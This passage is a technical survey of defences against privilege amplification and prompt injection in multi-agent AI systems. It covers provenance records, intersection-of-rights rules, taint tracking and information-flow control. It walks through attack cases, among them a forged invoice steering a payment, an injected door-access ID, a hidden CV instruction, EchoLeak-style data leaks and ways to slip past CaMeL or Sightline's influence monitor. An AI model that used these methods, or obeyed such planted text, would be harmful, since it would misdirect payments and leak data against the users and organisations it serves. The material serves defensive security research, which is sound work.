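A token shows who granted authority but doesn't show who influenced how that authority was used. Suppose a finance director authorises an agent to pay this week's invoices from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 each. The agent asks a second agent to read the invoices and a third to make the payments. One supplier sends a false correction that raises its bill from $1,200 to $4,800. The second agent reports the new figure, and the third pays that amount.

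The payment token records a chain from the director to the first agent to the third. Every signature is valid and the amount is within the limit. The chain omits the supplier because it granted no authority, and the second agent because it supplied a number but never held the token.

Signing each agent's output would fill part of this gap. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that signed permissions alone don't tie an agent's later output to its credential. With signed outputs, an investigator could show that the second agent reported $4,800, but the signature wouldn't reveal that the figure came from the supplier's email.

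That requires a record of what each step depended on. Surapani and colleagues describe a system, PCAS, that builds such a record while agents run, so that an investigator can ask what caused an action as well as who authorised it. In this example, the record would link the payment to the email. Full records slow agents down, so one proposal is to keep them only for high-risk actions and summarise the rest. Here the payment is high-risk, but the influence came from an email that an agent read, and many systems would class reading an email as low-risk. A summary of that step would need to include the sender's name to preserve the link to the supplier.

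## Deciding whose permissions an action must satisfy

A record that links a payment to the email behind it helps an investigator afterwards, but software could also check the record beforehand and refuse the payment. The software would need a rule about whose permissions count. Suppose the finance director of the five-action company asks the finance assistant to pay a bill, and the assistant reads an intern's wiki page while doing so. Of the two people, only the director may make payments. Five rules are in use or under study, and they would not all allow this payment.

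| Rule | An action may proceed if | The payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's rights | The agent's account may perform it | Allowed |
| Asking user's rights | The person who asked may perform it | Allowed |
| Rights fixed per task | The task needs it | Allowed, because the director asked for it |
| Mandatory access control | No central policy forbids the flow of information behind it | Depends on how the company labels the wiki |
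| Intersection of rights | Everyone who influenced it may perform it | Refused |

### Checking the agent, the user or the task

Checking the agent's rights or the asking user's rights doesn't prevent steering. Under either rule, an intern who can't make payments can trigger one through a page the agent reads, as long as whoever is checked has the right to pay. Checking the user's rights is also impossible when a schedule or an incoming record starts the agent, because there is no asking user.

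Rights set for each task are narrower. Ji and colleagues define T_q as the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request q, and they count any action outside T_q as privilege escalation. An assistant asked to summarise the news does not need to delete files, so deleting one is an escalation no matter who proposed it. T_q is hard to determine. Ji and colleagues treat it as something only an oracle knows, so real software has to estimate it from the request.

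An attacker can exploit a system's access even when the system calls the correct tools. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. In one test, a homeowner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to the message, and the system gave the attacker access. The tools and their order were correct, but the ID was wrong, and the system could only get an ID by reading the message.

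A rule about tasks can allow an action that a rule about people would block, and vice versa. If the intern's page supplies the account number for the director's bill, the payment is part of the task, but the intern has gained influence over payments. If the director's notes lead the assistant to pay a second bill that the director never mentioned, the payment falls outside the task, but nobody has gained any rights. Siu and colleagues therefore require an action to pass separate tests for the source of the instruction and the user's objective, as well as a test for data that crosses permission boundaries.

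### Fixed labels on agents and tools

Mandatory access control applies one central policy to every flow of information, and individual programs cannot override it. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent on this principle. It gives every tool, agent and database a set of labels, such as whether its content is trusted or unfiltered and how sensitive its operations are. As the agents run, SEAgent draws a graph of where information has travelled. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against a list of policies and then blocks the call, asks the user or allows it. One policy, for example, blocks any path from an unfiltered database to a tool of more than low sensitivity.

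On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, a similar benchmark that Ji and colleagues extended with poisoned databases, success rates of 7% to 80% also fell to zero with SEAgent. Attacks on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, succeeded 0.8% of the time on AgentDojo, but 43% to 55% of the time when poisoned text reached its planning component.

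SEAgent interfered little with ordinary work in most tests. It wrongly flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and two (5%) of those that needed three or more. Both of the flagged tasks used Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered". In another test, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, correct tool calls averaged 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. The drop was larger on two-tool tasks, from 74% to 50%.

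These results depend on correct labels and on policies that Ji and colleagues wrote with these kinds of attack in mind. They offer only case studies for attacks between agents. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no policy, so a gap in the policies can let an attack through.

The larger problem for privilege amplification is that each label applies to a tool or database, not an author. If the company marks its wiki as unfiltered, SEAgent may block a payment even when the director wrote the page, but marking the wiki as trusted also lets the intern's text through. No single label fits an engineer's page either, because engineers may merge code but not make payments.

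### From integrity levels to shared rights

Tracking authors individually leads to the intersection rule. The idea goes back to Biba's low-water mark, a policy from the 1970s for protecting military data from tampering. Each program and file has an integrity level, and a program's level can drop when it reads a file:

level after reading = min(program's level, file's level)

The program may then change only files at or below its own level. Its level cannot rise again until the program is restarted, so careless reading can leave it unable to finish its work.

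*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) applied this policy to ordinary Linux systems, with a high level for system files and a low level for users' files and programs that read from the network. LOMAC demotes any high-level process that reads a low-level file. It can't detect whether the file has compromised the process, so it treats the process as compromised, which is sensible for a language model too. To avoid breaking applications, Fraser left many files at the low level, where LOMAC does not protect them from low-level processes. Researchers at Stony Brook University call it "self-revocation" when a program loses rights partway through its work and fails in ways its developers never planned for.

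In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) replaced levels with sets of rights for applications that combine trusted and untrusted code. Java and Microsoft's .NET already used stack inspection, which limits running code to the rights shared by everything on the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not finished. This protects a trusted library from an untrusted caller, but it fails when the trusted program is the caller. In one of their examples, a trusted program calls a plug-in to get the name of a temporary file, then deletes the file with that name. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. The plug-in has left the stack by the time the deletion starts, so the check covers only trusted code.

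Abadi and Fournet instead take the intersection over all code that has run, finished or not:

current rights ← current rights ∩ rights of the code now running

The plug-in has no right to delete files, so the program loses that right when it calls the plug-in. A programmer can restore the right with a construct called Accept, but is responsible for checking the plug-in's result first. An agent that reads a web page and then acts is in the same position as the program.

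Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, applied a similar rule to Android phones. Any app could send Android's Settings app a message that switched Wi-Fi or location tracking on or off, even if the user had never given it permission to do so. They built attacks on 15 such flaws in 5 of Android's 16 core apps. Under their remedy, when app D receives a message from app R, D keeps only the permissions they share:

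P(D) ← P(D) ∩ P(R)

Felt and colleagues exempted replies from their Android rule to keep apps working. For example, one app finds bars that serve a particular beer. It uses a separate barcode scanner app to identify a bottle, then sends the result and the user's location to a server. The scanner has no location permission, so the beer app would stop working if receiving the scanner's reply reduced the beer app's rights. Felt and colleagues considered attacks through replies uncommon, but most attacks on agents arrive this way, because web pages, tickets and documents reach the model as replies to its own tool calls. A rule for agents therefore has to cover replies and accept the disruption that the Android exemption avoided.

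### The rule in Conflux

Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt published in November 2026, applies the intersection to people, using the permissions that an organisation already keeps. It defines escalation for one action at a time. Let P_t(u, a) mean that principal u may perform action a at time t, and let I(e, a) be the set of principals whose information influenced a during a run e. Then:

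a escalates privilege ⇔ P_t(u, a) is false for some u in I(e, a)

Influence includes selecting a tool, a recipient or the next step, as well as supplying a value. Nobody can observe I directly, because it depends on what happened inside the model. Conflux works instead with a recorded set called the decision context:

DC(e, a) = authors of everything the run has read ∪ authors of the arguments that matter for permission

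This set should contain everyone in I, and it may contain people who had no real influence. The rule is then:

permit a only if DC(e, a) is known and not empty, and P(u, a) is true for every u in DC(e, a)

If even one input has an unknown author, Conflux treats the whole context as unknown and refuses the action. Further checks, such as on who may read the data, can block an action that passes this test but cannot allow one that fails it.

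The finance assistant's context starts with a request from the director, who is allowed to do everything except merge code. Each later row of the table adds one text to that request.

| What the assistant has read | Decision context | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| The director's request | Director | File tickets, edit the wiki, read records, pay |
| The request and an engineer's page | Director, engineer | File tickets, edit the wiki, read records |
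| The request and an intern's page | Director, intern | File tickets, edit the wiki |
| The request and a customer's ticket | Director, customer | File tickets |
| The request and a page by an unknown author | Unknown | Nothing |

After reading the intern's page, the assistant can only file tickets and edit the wiki, the two permissions that the director and the intern share. Conflux blocks the payment whether the page is an attack, an honest note or irrelevant to the bill. If all three of the company's agents followed the rule and the records were accurate, none of the 9 amplified pairs would remain.

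Reading more can never restore a permission, a property that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call monotonicity. If a set of principals X is part of a larger set Y, any action that everyone in Y may perform is also one that everyone in X may perform:

X ⊆ Y ⇒ Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X)

They also prove that no safe rule using only the decision context and the permissions can allow more actions, because any extra action would be forbidden to somebody in the context. A system can refuse less only if it has a more precise record of who influenced what or the organisation changes its permissions.

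### Why the model cannot enforce the rule

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that neither a well-trained model nor a filter that examines what the model reads can guarantee the same result. Their argument builds on the earlier case in which Ava and an attacker write identically worded documents. Suppose Ava may perform the action that the text proposes, the attacker may not, and the user's request is the same in both runs. A deterministic defence that relies only on the request and on what the model reads or produces must give the same answer both times, so it will either wrongly allow the action when the attacker wrote the document or wrongly refuse it when Ava did.

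The argument rules out a filter that is guaranteed to stop every attack, but a filter may still stop most of them. The argument also assumes that nothing in the text reveals the true author. Software could label every document with its author's name, but an attacker could type the same name, so something outside the model would still have to separate genuine names from forged ones.

Permissions alone are also not enough, because they don't show which permitted action a person wants. The director, for example, is allowed to both pay a bill and edit the wiki. Conflux leaves the choice between them to the model and limits only the options. Limiting each task to the actions it needs can therefore complement the intersection rule by ruling out actions that everyone involved is allowed to perform but nobody requested.

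### The confinement theorem

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action in a run escalates privilege if five assumptions hold:

1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check and runs only if the check permits it (complete mediation).
2. The records name the author of every input that influences the model or the action, including anyone who controls which inputs arrive (accurate provenance).
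3. The software really does apply the intersection rule (conformance).
4. Just before acting, the software repeats the check and confirms that the action is the one it approved. If a permission changes before the action runs, the software refuses (binding).
5. The decision context is neither unknown nor empty (known context).

The proof follows the run one event at a time and shows that the recorded context includes everyone who has contributed so far. Reading a document adds its authors, and a model call adds nobody. When the agent proposes an action, mediation ensures that it is checked. The software applies the rule to a known context, so everyone in that context may perform any action that passes. Binding ensures that this is still true of the action that runs. Accurate provenance means that the context includes everyone who influenced the action. Everyone who influenced the action may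 therefore perform it, so by definition it does not escalate privilege.

The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, of which accurate provenance is the hardest to meet. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a gateway that delivers a message from a trusted person but withholds another message that contradicts it. The provenance record lists the trusted person but not whoever controls the gateway, even though withholding the message changed what the agent did. The theorem also doesn't prove that Conflux's software meets the assumptions. Conflux's trials on AgentDojo only read data, so they provide no evidence about blocking real payments or edits.

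### Laundering an author out of the record

Copying text can break the provenance assumption even when the software works correctly. If the finance director copies an intern's paragraph about a supplier's bank details into a new wiki page, the wiki records the director as the only author. When the assistant reads that page, the director is the only author represented in its context, so Conflux lets it pay the account that the intern chose. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this laundering. It would also happen if Bob pasted Eve's false sales figures into his own plan.

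To prevent it, the recorded authors of a document must include the authors of everything that went into it. If A(d) is the set of recorded authors of document d:

A(d′) ⊆ A(d) for every direct source d′ of d

Conflux applies this to text that its agents produce, because each output inherits the full context of the run. Text that people write is harder to track. A company's own editor could record the source of pasted text, but not of a retyped account number. The theorem assumes that the records are right in such cases.

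Losing the intern's name is sometimes harmless. If the director telephoned the supplier to confirm the details, the company may accept them as the director's own. That would be endorsement, a deliberate decision to rely on the data. But a pasted paragraph doesn't show whether anybody checked it.

### Acting before reading

Because permissions can only shrink during a run, the order of the steps matters. Suppose the director asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill and correct the spelling on the intern's page. If the assistant pays first, the payment goes through because only the director is in the context. It can then read and correct the page, because both people may edit the wiki. If it reads the page first, Conflux blocks the payment.

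Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat this as a planning problem. A planner searches for an order of actions in which Conflux would allow each one when its turn comes. Among the plans that work, it prefers those with fewer new principals, sensitive reads, irreversible effects and separate branches. A branch is an isolated run that can read a risky document without exposing the main run to it.

Sometimes a task must be split into branches. In one of the paper's examples, principals A and B may each perform one action but not the other's, and each action uses a document supplied by the principal who may perform it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose finishing A's part before reading B's document, then doing B's. In a single run, however, their own rule would block the second action because A would still be in the context. The plan works only if each part has its own run, started by someone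 who may perform that action.

Reordering the steps doesn't help when an action needs the other person's data. If the amount of the bill appears only on the intern's page, the assistant must read that page before paying. Moving the read to a branch doesn't help either, because the amount it returns is still labelled with the intern's name. Even when acting early works, an assistant that pays before reading anything can miss a genuine warning on the wiki that somebody has hijacked the supplier's account.

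A fresh run restores the lost permissions, but only if the old text has been cleared. For this reason, SEAgent clears both the model's context and its graph after each request. Ji and colleagues point out that if it cleared only the graph, an instruction from an earlier search result could influence the next request with no record of where it came from.

### Ordinary work mixes ranks

Organisations routinely let people influence actions that they aren't allowed to perform. A supplier's invoice has to influence its payment, but no company lets suppliers make payments from its account. Applied literally, the intersection rule would stop an agent from paying any invoice it had read. A customer's ticket would stop the support agent from looking up that customer's own record, because customers aren't allowed to read records. Even a bug report from the finance director would stop the coding agent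 from merging the fix, because the director isn't allowed to merge code.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann similarly consider Abadi and Fournet's method safe but say it can stop authorised code from running. People could also deliberately block an agent's work by getting it to read something they wrote. Felt and colleagues anticipated this problem on Android and let each app choose whose messages to accept.

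Some refusals come from imprecise records of influence rather than the rule itself. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording influence on 351 artificial cases, including 208 tasks that an agent could complete without escalation and 48 cases in which escalation was possible.

| Who the record includes | Average number of people | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases left open |
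|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who asked | 1.0 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the text | 8.6 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Those who actually wrote it | 3.1 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Recording only the person who asked amounts to checking that user's rights, and it left every vulnerable case unprotected. Recording everyone with edit access is easy but refused 17% of the safe tasks. Recording exact authorship removed those refusals, but it would still block the invoice because the supplier wrote it. The rule is supposed to block the remaining 95 cases, so they don't count as wrong refusals even if an organisation would want some of those tasks done. The figures were produced without a language model, so they don't show how often a working agent would fail.

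A company can recover some of this work with narrower permissions. It might let a supplier cause payments to its own registered account, up to the value of its order. Conflux can check argument values for each principal as well as the type of action, so the company can grant this permission without letting the supplier direct money anywhere else. But somebody has to write and maintain such grants, and nobody can list the acceptable fixes for a bug report in advance. The plain rule therefore works better for actions that few people should influence, such as changing payroll accounts, than for work that begins with a stranger's request.

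### Wrong permissions and collusion

The rule also relies on the organisation's permissions being correct. If an intern once helped the finance team and can still make payments, the rule won't stop the assistant from making a payment after reading the intern's page. If someone lacks a permission they should have, the rule blocks legitimate work.

A strict rule can lead people to grant broader permissions than a task needs. Felt and colleagues' proposed scheme would have required the beer-finding app to have camera permission just to ask the barcode scanner for help. A company whose agents keep refusing interns' payment requests might likewise give the interns payment rights, which they could then use directly. An advantage of relying on existing permissions is that a correction takes effect at the next check, without anybody updating a separate set of labels.

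Whether collusion works depends on what each person may do. An intern and a customer gain nothing by both writing to the finance assistant, because neither may make payments. But if two engineers who may each merge code agree to merge something harmful, the rule allows it, so a company that wants independent approval has to require it separately.

Colluders can also avoid the check altogether. Bugiel, Davi and colleagues (2012) note in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* that apps can collude through the file system, which bypasses checks on the messages between them. They conclude that protection must also cover the operating system's kernel. Agents have the same weakness if they share a folder or cache that the provenance records don't cover.

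### Messages

Conflux's theorem does not cover messages, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat as disclosures and leave to separate checks on who may see the content and who has consented. The theorem therefore does not guarantee protection against attacks like EchoLeak, in which Copilot's answer carried internal data to an outsider.

A company could add "email an outsider" to its list of actions and require everyone whose text is in the context to have that permission. A customer's ticket could then no longer cause such an email. But most employees are allowed to email outsiders, so an intern's page could still lead the director's assistant to send salary details to a stranger. Preventing that requires a confidentiality label that specifies who may read the salaries.

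When a copilot only answers the person who asked, there may be no action to refuse. For the intersection rule to protect Bob from Eve's false sales figures, the company would also have to apply it to what the copilot may tell him, or to the evidence he must attach to a request to close the region.

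## Labelling data and tracking its influence through a model

To apply the intersection rule, software needs a record of who has influenced each action. Taint tracking builds this record by labelling everything an agent reads and passing the labels on to whatever the agent produces. Information-flow control (IFC) adds a policy that blocks forbidden flows. Both techniques are much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning showed how to arrange security labels in a mathematical structure called a lattice, which systems for agents still use.

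### Lattices and the two kinds of label

A lattice is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining them. The order is written ⊑, and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. The combining rule, called the join and written ⊔, gives the lowest label at or above both of the labels it combines. A result computed from two inputs takes the join of their labels, so mixing data can't remove a restriction.

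The simplest lattices have two labels. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where only trusted data is allowed. For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret. A system that tracks both gives each piece of data a pair of labels, from (trusted, public) at the bottom of the lattice to (untrusted, secret) at the top.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES and defines labels that are sets of people.

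| Label | With two levels | With sets of people | Join of {A, B} and {B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Trusted or untrusted | Everyone who may have written the data | Union: {A, B, C} |
| Confidentiality | Public or secret | Everyone who may read the data | Intersection: {B} |

A system with only two labels, trusted and untrusted, can't separate an intern from a director, even if every wiki page has its own label. If the five-action company labels the intern's page as trusted, the intern can use it to cause payments. If it labels the page as untrusted and requires trusted data for wiki edits, the system blocks any edit influenced by the page, even one the intern could make by hand. Allowing untrusted data to influence wiki edits would remove that block, but it would also let customers change the wiki, because their tickets are untrusted too.

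A third level would separate interns from customers, but no single ranking fits both engineers and the director, because each may do something the other may not. Writer sets avoid this problem because the software can look up what each person in the set may do. The decision context in Conflux is a label of this kind. Costa and colleagues' experiments used only the two integrity levels, so they did not test writer sets.

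Reader sets protect secrets in the same way. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. The table adds writer sets to Microsoft's example.

| Text added to the context | Possible writers so far | Permitted readers so far |
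|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | Alex | Everyone |
| Priya's email | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email | Alex, Priya, Marco | Alex |

The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not decide on its own to send it to Marco. This restriction applies even though no attacker is involved, and whether or not Marco asked for the figures. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

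### The tracking loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. In its basic form, the loop works as follows:

1. The software labels the system prompt and the user's request, normally as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, it attaches a label to the whole result or to separate fields, such as an email's sender and body.
3. The software adds the result to the context and joins its label to the context's label.
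4. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call. The call and all its arguments take the context's label.
5. A policy engine checks those labels before the call runs, and stops any call that breaks the policy.
6. If the call runs, its result takes the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any data the tool read. Anything the tool wrote takes the same label. The loop then returns to step 3.

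The central steps are short in symbols:

ℓ_context ← ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_result

ℓ_call = ℓ_context

Costa and colleagues give two example policies for step 5. A consequential action may run only if its label is trusted, and a message may be sent only if every recipient is in the reader set. A company could also apply the intersection rule at this step by requiring that everyone in the writer set has permission to make the call. An attacker who persuades the model to propose a bad call still can't get it to change the label, because the model never handles labels.

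A policy on who may read the data limits where it can go, but doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent. Microsoft suggests treating a link to an unapproved website as a message to the public. That rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak, in which a browser sent internal data to the attacker by loading an image.

### Why labels spread too far

In ordinary software, the code shows which inputs affect an output. A program that multiplies a price by a quantity never uses the customer's name, so a tracker can leave the name's label off the total. A model call has no such code to inspect, and any token in the context may affect the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore calls passing labels through a model an open problem, and concludes that for now the output must take the labels of all the inputs. *Flowsh* (2026), which tracks labels through the shell commands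 that agents run, likewise gives every output of a command the labels of all its inputs, even those that had no effect.

The result is over-tainting, where labels spread to data that their sources never influenced. Suppose 5% of the texts an agent might read are low-trust and each read is independent of the others. The chance that the context contains only trusted text after n reads is:

P(clean) = 0.95ⁿ

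If each read has an independent 5% chance of bringing in low-trust text, the chance that the context is still clean is just under half after 14 reads, about 36% after 20, and about 8% after 50. Real reads are rarely independent. If low-trust texts cluster in certain tasks, those tasks lose their permissions almost every time, while other tasks stay clean for longer. A support agent, for example, reads a customer's ticket in every run, so its context is never clean.

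With writer sets, how often an agent can still take an action depends on the action. If 5% of texts come from people who may not make payments and 30% from people who may not merge code, an agent that has read 20 texts can still make payments 36% of the time but can merge code less than 0.1% of the time.

Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce an agent's performance on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. The table compares a basic agent with and without the checks.

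| Type of task | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% |

Travel tasks still worked because many of them use tools that the policy allows after the agent reads untrusted data. Many banking tasks failed because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, a problem that tracking can't fix.

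The same checks reduced successful attacks from 152 to none, by Costa and colleagues' count. AgentDojo still scored some attacks as successes, but the team inspected these and ruled them out. In some, the attack changed the agent's text without changing its tool calls or leaking secrets. Excluding these is reasonable in a test of tool calls, but Eve misled Bob with exactly this kind of text. The team also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, and a company facing unknown attackers can't assume that its labels are.

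### Finding which inputs mattered

Software could remove many labels if it could tell which inputs influenced an output. One approach, by Siddiqui and others, estimates which messages influenced the model's answer, then generates a new answer from those messages alone. As Costa and colleagues explain, the new answer can carry a less restrictive label. The model didn't see the omitted messages when it wrote that answer, although they may have affected which messages the software kept.

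Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, instead measure influence as a quantity. They take one passage of the prompt, slightly alter the numbers that represent it inside the model, and calculate how far the probabilities of the next word move. In their example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, against 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the remaining text. The score for a passage T is:

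GIF(T) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Each λᵢ is the output's sensitivity to changes in one direction, and τ sets their size. Štorek and colleagues prove that the score does not understate the true flow as τ approaches zero. The proof covers tiny changes around one prompt, but a company wants to know what would have happened if the candidate had sent a different CV.

That difference matters most when the model gives one next word nearly all the probability. If only two next words are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the sensitivity contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the words are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. An instruction that makes one word almost certain can therefore score close to zero, because a tiny change to its wording wouldn't alter the answer.

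In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in practice. They tested model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, all words other than the chosen one had a combined probability below 1% in one output in five. The researchers built their own version of GIF for the comparison and set it to miss 5% of real influences overall. All its misses fell among the most confident fifth of outputs, where it missed 27% of real influences. Štorek and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection on three agent benchmarks, but detection rates alone don't show how many harmless inputs a method also flags.

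Sightline uses the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. To a first approximation, a passage that receives no attention can't affect the output, but models also attend to passages they don't use. Sightline learns from labelled examples which kinds of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold for counting a passage as used so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of real influences. With that share set at 1%, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

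Xu and colleagues also tried Sightline on 120 steps from AgentDojo runs under attack. It removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed about 4% of real influences. All 34 calls that carried out an attack kept their untrusted label, so a policy that blocks calls with that label would have stopped them all. With so few calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%.

In the earlier example, if none of the low-trust texts mattered and Sightline cleared half of them, the chance of a clean context after 20 reads would rise from 36% to 60%. But the limit on misses holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker can make that condition fail by testing wordings until one influences the model without Sightline detecting it. A company could reasonably use such a tool for honest mistakes and small sums, but not as the only check on a large payment.

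*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each source influenced an output. Someone would still have to decide how much influence an intern may have on a payment. Even perfect estimates would not unblock the supplier's invoice, because the invoice does determine the payment.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can influence an action in two ways. In an explicit flow, the data ends up in the action, as when an agent copies an account number from an email into a payment. In an implicit flow, the data only determines which action happens. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails an attacker the word "rich!" if a customer's balance exceeds some amount. The attacker learns from the email that the balance is above that amount, even though the word isn't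 secret.

A tracker can catch this by giving the email the label of the condition that triggered it, as CaMeL does. Garby and colleagues show that a longer program can still get past CaMeL:

1. The program starts with two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, both true.
2. If the balance is high, it sets *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, it sets *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, it sends the email.

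When the balance is high, step 2 marks *tmp* as secret. The program then skips step 3, so *rich* stays true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, the program skips step 2, and step 3 sets *rich* to false. In both cases *rich* reveals whether the balance is high but is labelled public. The tracker misses this because it only updates labels on steps that run.

FIDES makes a limited promise about secrets, called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of an agent's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy means:

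d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider ⇒ g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to an outsider

Because g is fixed, this doesn't cover what the outsider learns from which steps the agent chose. A stronger property, noninterference, covers that too by requiring that what an outsider sees not depend on the secrets at all. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

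The same question arises about untrusted text in privilege amplification. The basic FIDES loop handles much of the implicit influence, because the whole tool call, including the choice of tool, takes the context's label. If an intern's page leads the assistant to make a payment, the payment carries the page's label even if it contains none of the page's words. But if the page leads the assistant not to pay a bill, no check runs, because there is no tool call to check. FIDES also doesn't normally check answers to the user, so explicit secrecy and the policies on tool calls don't protect Bob.

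Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value and every conversation carries a label, and every step of a program passes labels on. The theorem covers all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. It also allows for the randomness of models by requiring that changes to untrusted inputs leave the probabilities of trusted results unchanged, whereas the FIDES proof assumes a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and the theorems describe the same software that runs the agent.

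The theorem has two deliberate exceptions. First, a program can use the *endorse* command to treat untrusted data as trusted. An auditor can find this command in the code, and endorsing data for integrity doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. Second, the theorem doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. This normally leaks about one bit per run, but software that keeps retrying can leak more. Garby and colleagues describe such a retry loop around CaMeL's tracker. At one bit per attempt, about 20 attempts would reveal a balance of up to a million dollars.

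On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Attacks can succeed despite a proof of noninterference, because the proof guarantees only that the software follows the labels and endorsements people have chosen.

### Reconstructing influence after the fact

FIDES and LLMbda must decide before an action runs. An auditor working afterwards has more time and can examine the whole record of a run. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditing tool called NeuroTaint that looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. It starts with cheap tests for explicit flows:

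1. It looks for a unique marker that it attached to the source text.
2. It looks for shared wording between the source and the action.
3. It compares their meanings, which can catch a paraphrase.
4. It compares the action with small parts of the source, in case the relevant sentence is buried in a long page.

If these find nothing, NeuroTaint looks for an implicit flow. It replaces the source with neutral text and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. In one test case, a false search result contains an instruction for the agent to send its research to an outside address before running any code. The data sent need not contain any of the result's wording, but the agent would not have sent anything without the result.

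Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that models had repeatedly reworded or that reappeared from memory in a weaker form. Most false alarms came from actions on the same topic as an untrusted source, or from facts that the model could produce without that source.

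These are strong results, but Cai and colleagues designed both the tool and the test. They labelled each scenario by the flow it was supposed to contain, so the tool can appear to miss a flow that never occurred because the model resisted the attack. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, recall fell to 0.547. The test for implicit flows also relies on the output of a model that reads the attacker's text.

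FIDES scored a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540 in the same test. Over-tainting would explain the low precision. The low recall is harder to explain, because the basic loop would mark every call that follows an untrusted read in the same session. The version that Cai and colleagues tested relied on known paths between tools and flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, so the misses may come from how they adapted FIDES.

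A NeuroTaint audit takes about a quarter of a second per step and doesn't delay the agent, but it doesn't block any actions either. It could help a company find out which email led to a wrong payment, or reveal a path missing from the company's map, but only after the money had gone.

### Keeping labels after a session ends

Labels held in an agent's working memory disappear when the session ends, while the labelled text may remain in files and stored memories. One remedy is to store each label with its data. Flowsh keeps a file's labels in the file's extended attributes, small fields stored alongside the contents, so the labels persist across commands and sessions. When it runs a command, it trusts only labels that existed before the command started. Some kinds of copying lose these attributes, however, and Git, for example, doesn't record them.

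*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's earlier results. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the invoice with its untrusted label and restores that label when the agent retrieves the account number. The model that plans Tuesday's task receives only a description of the invoice, not its contents.

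In tests that spread tasks over several requests, attacks on SPA succeeded 0.2% of the time. When a later request needed an earlier result, SPA retrieved it in 90% of cases. SPA also keeps labels between requests, so their restrictions still apply in later ones. Turning on the label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because SPA did not let untrusted results determine sensitive actions.

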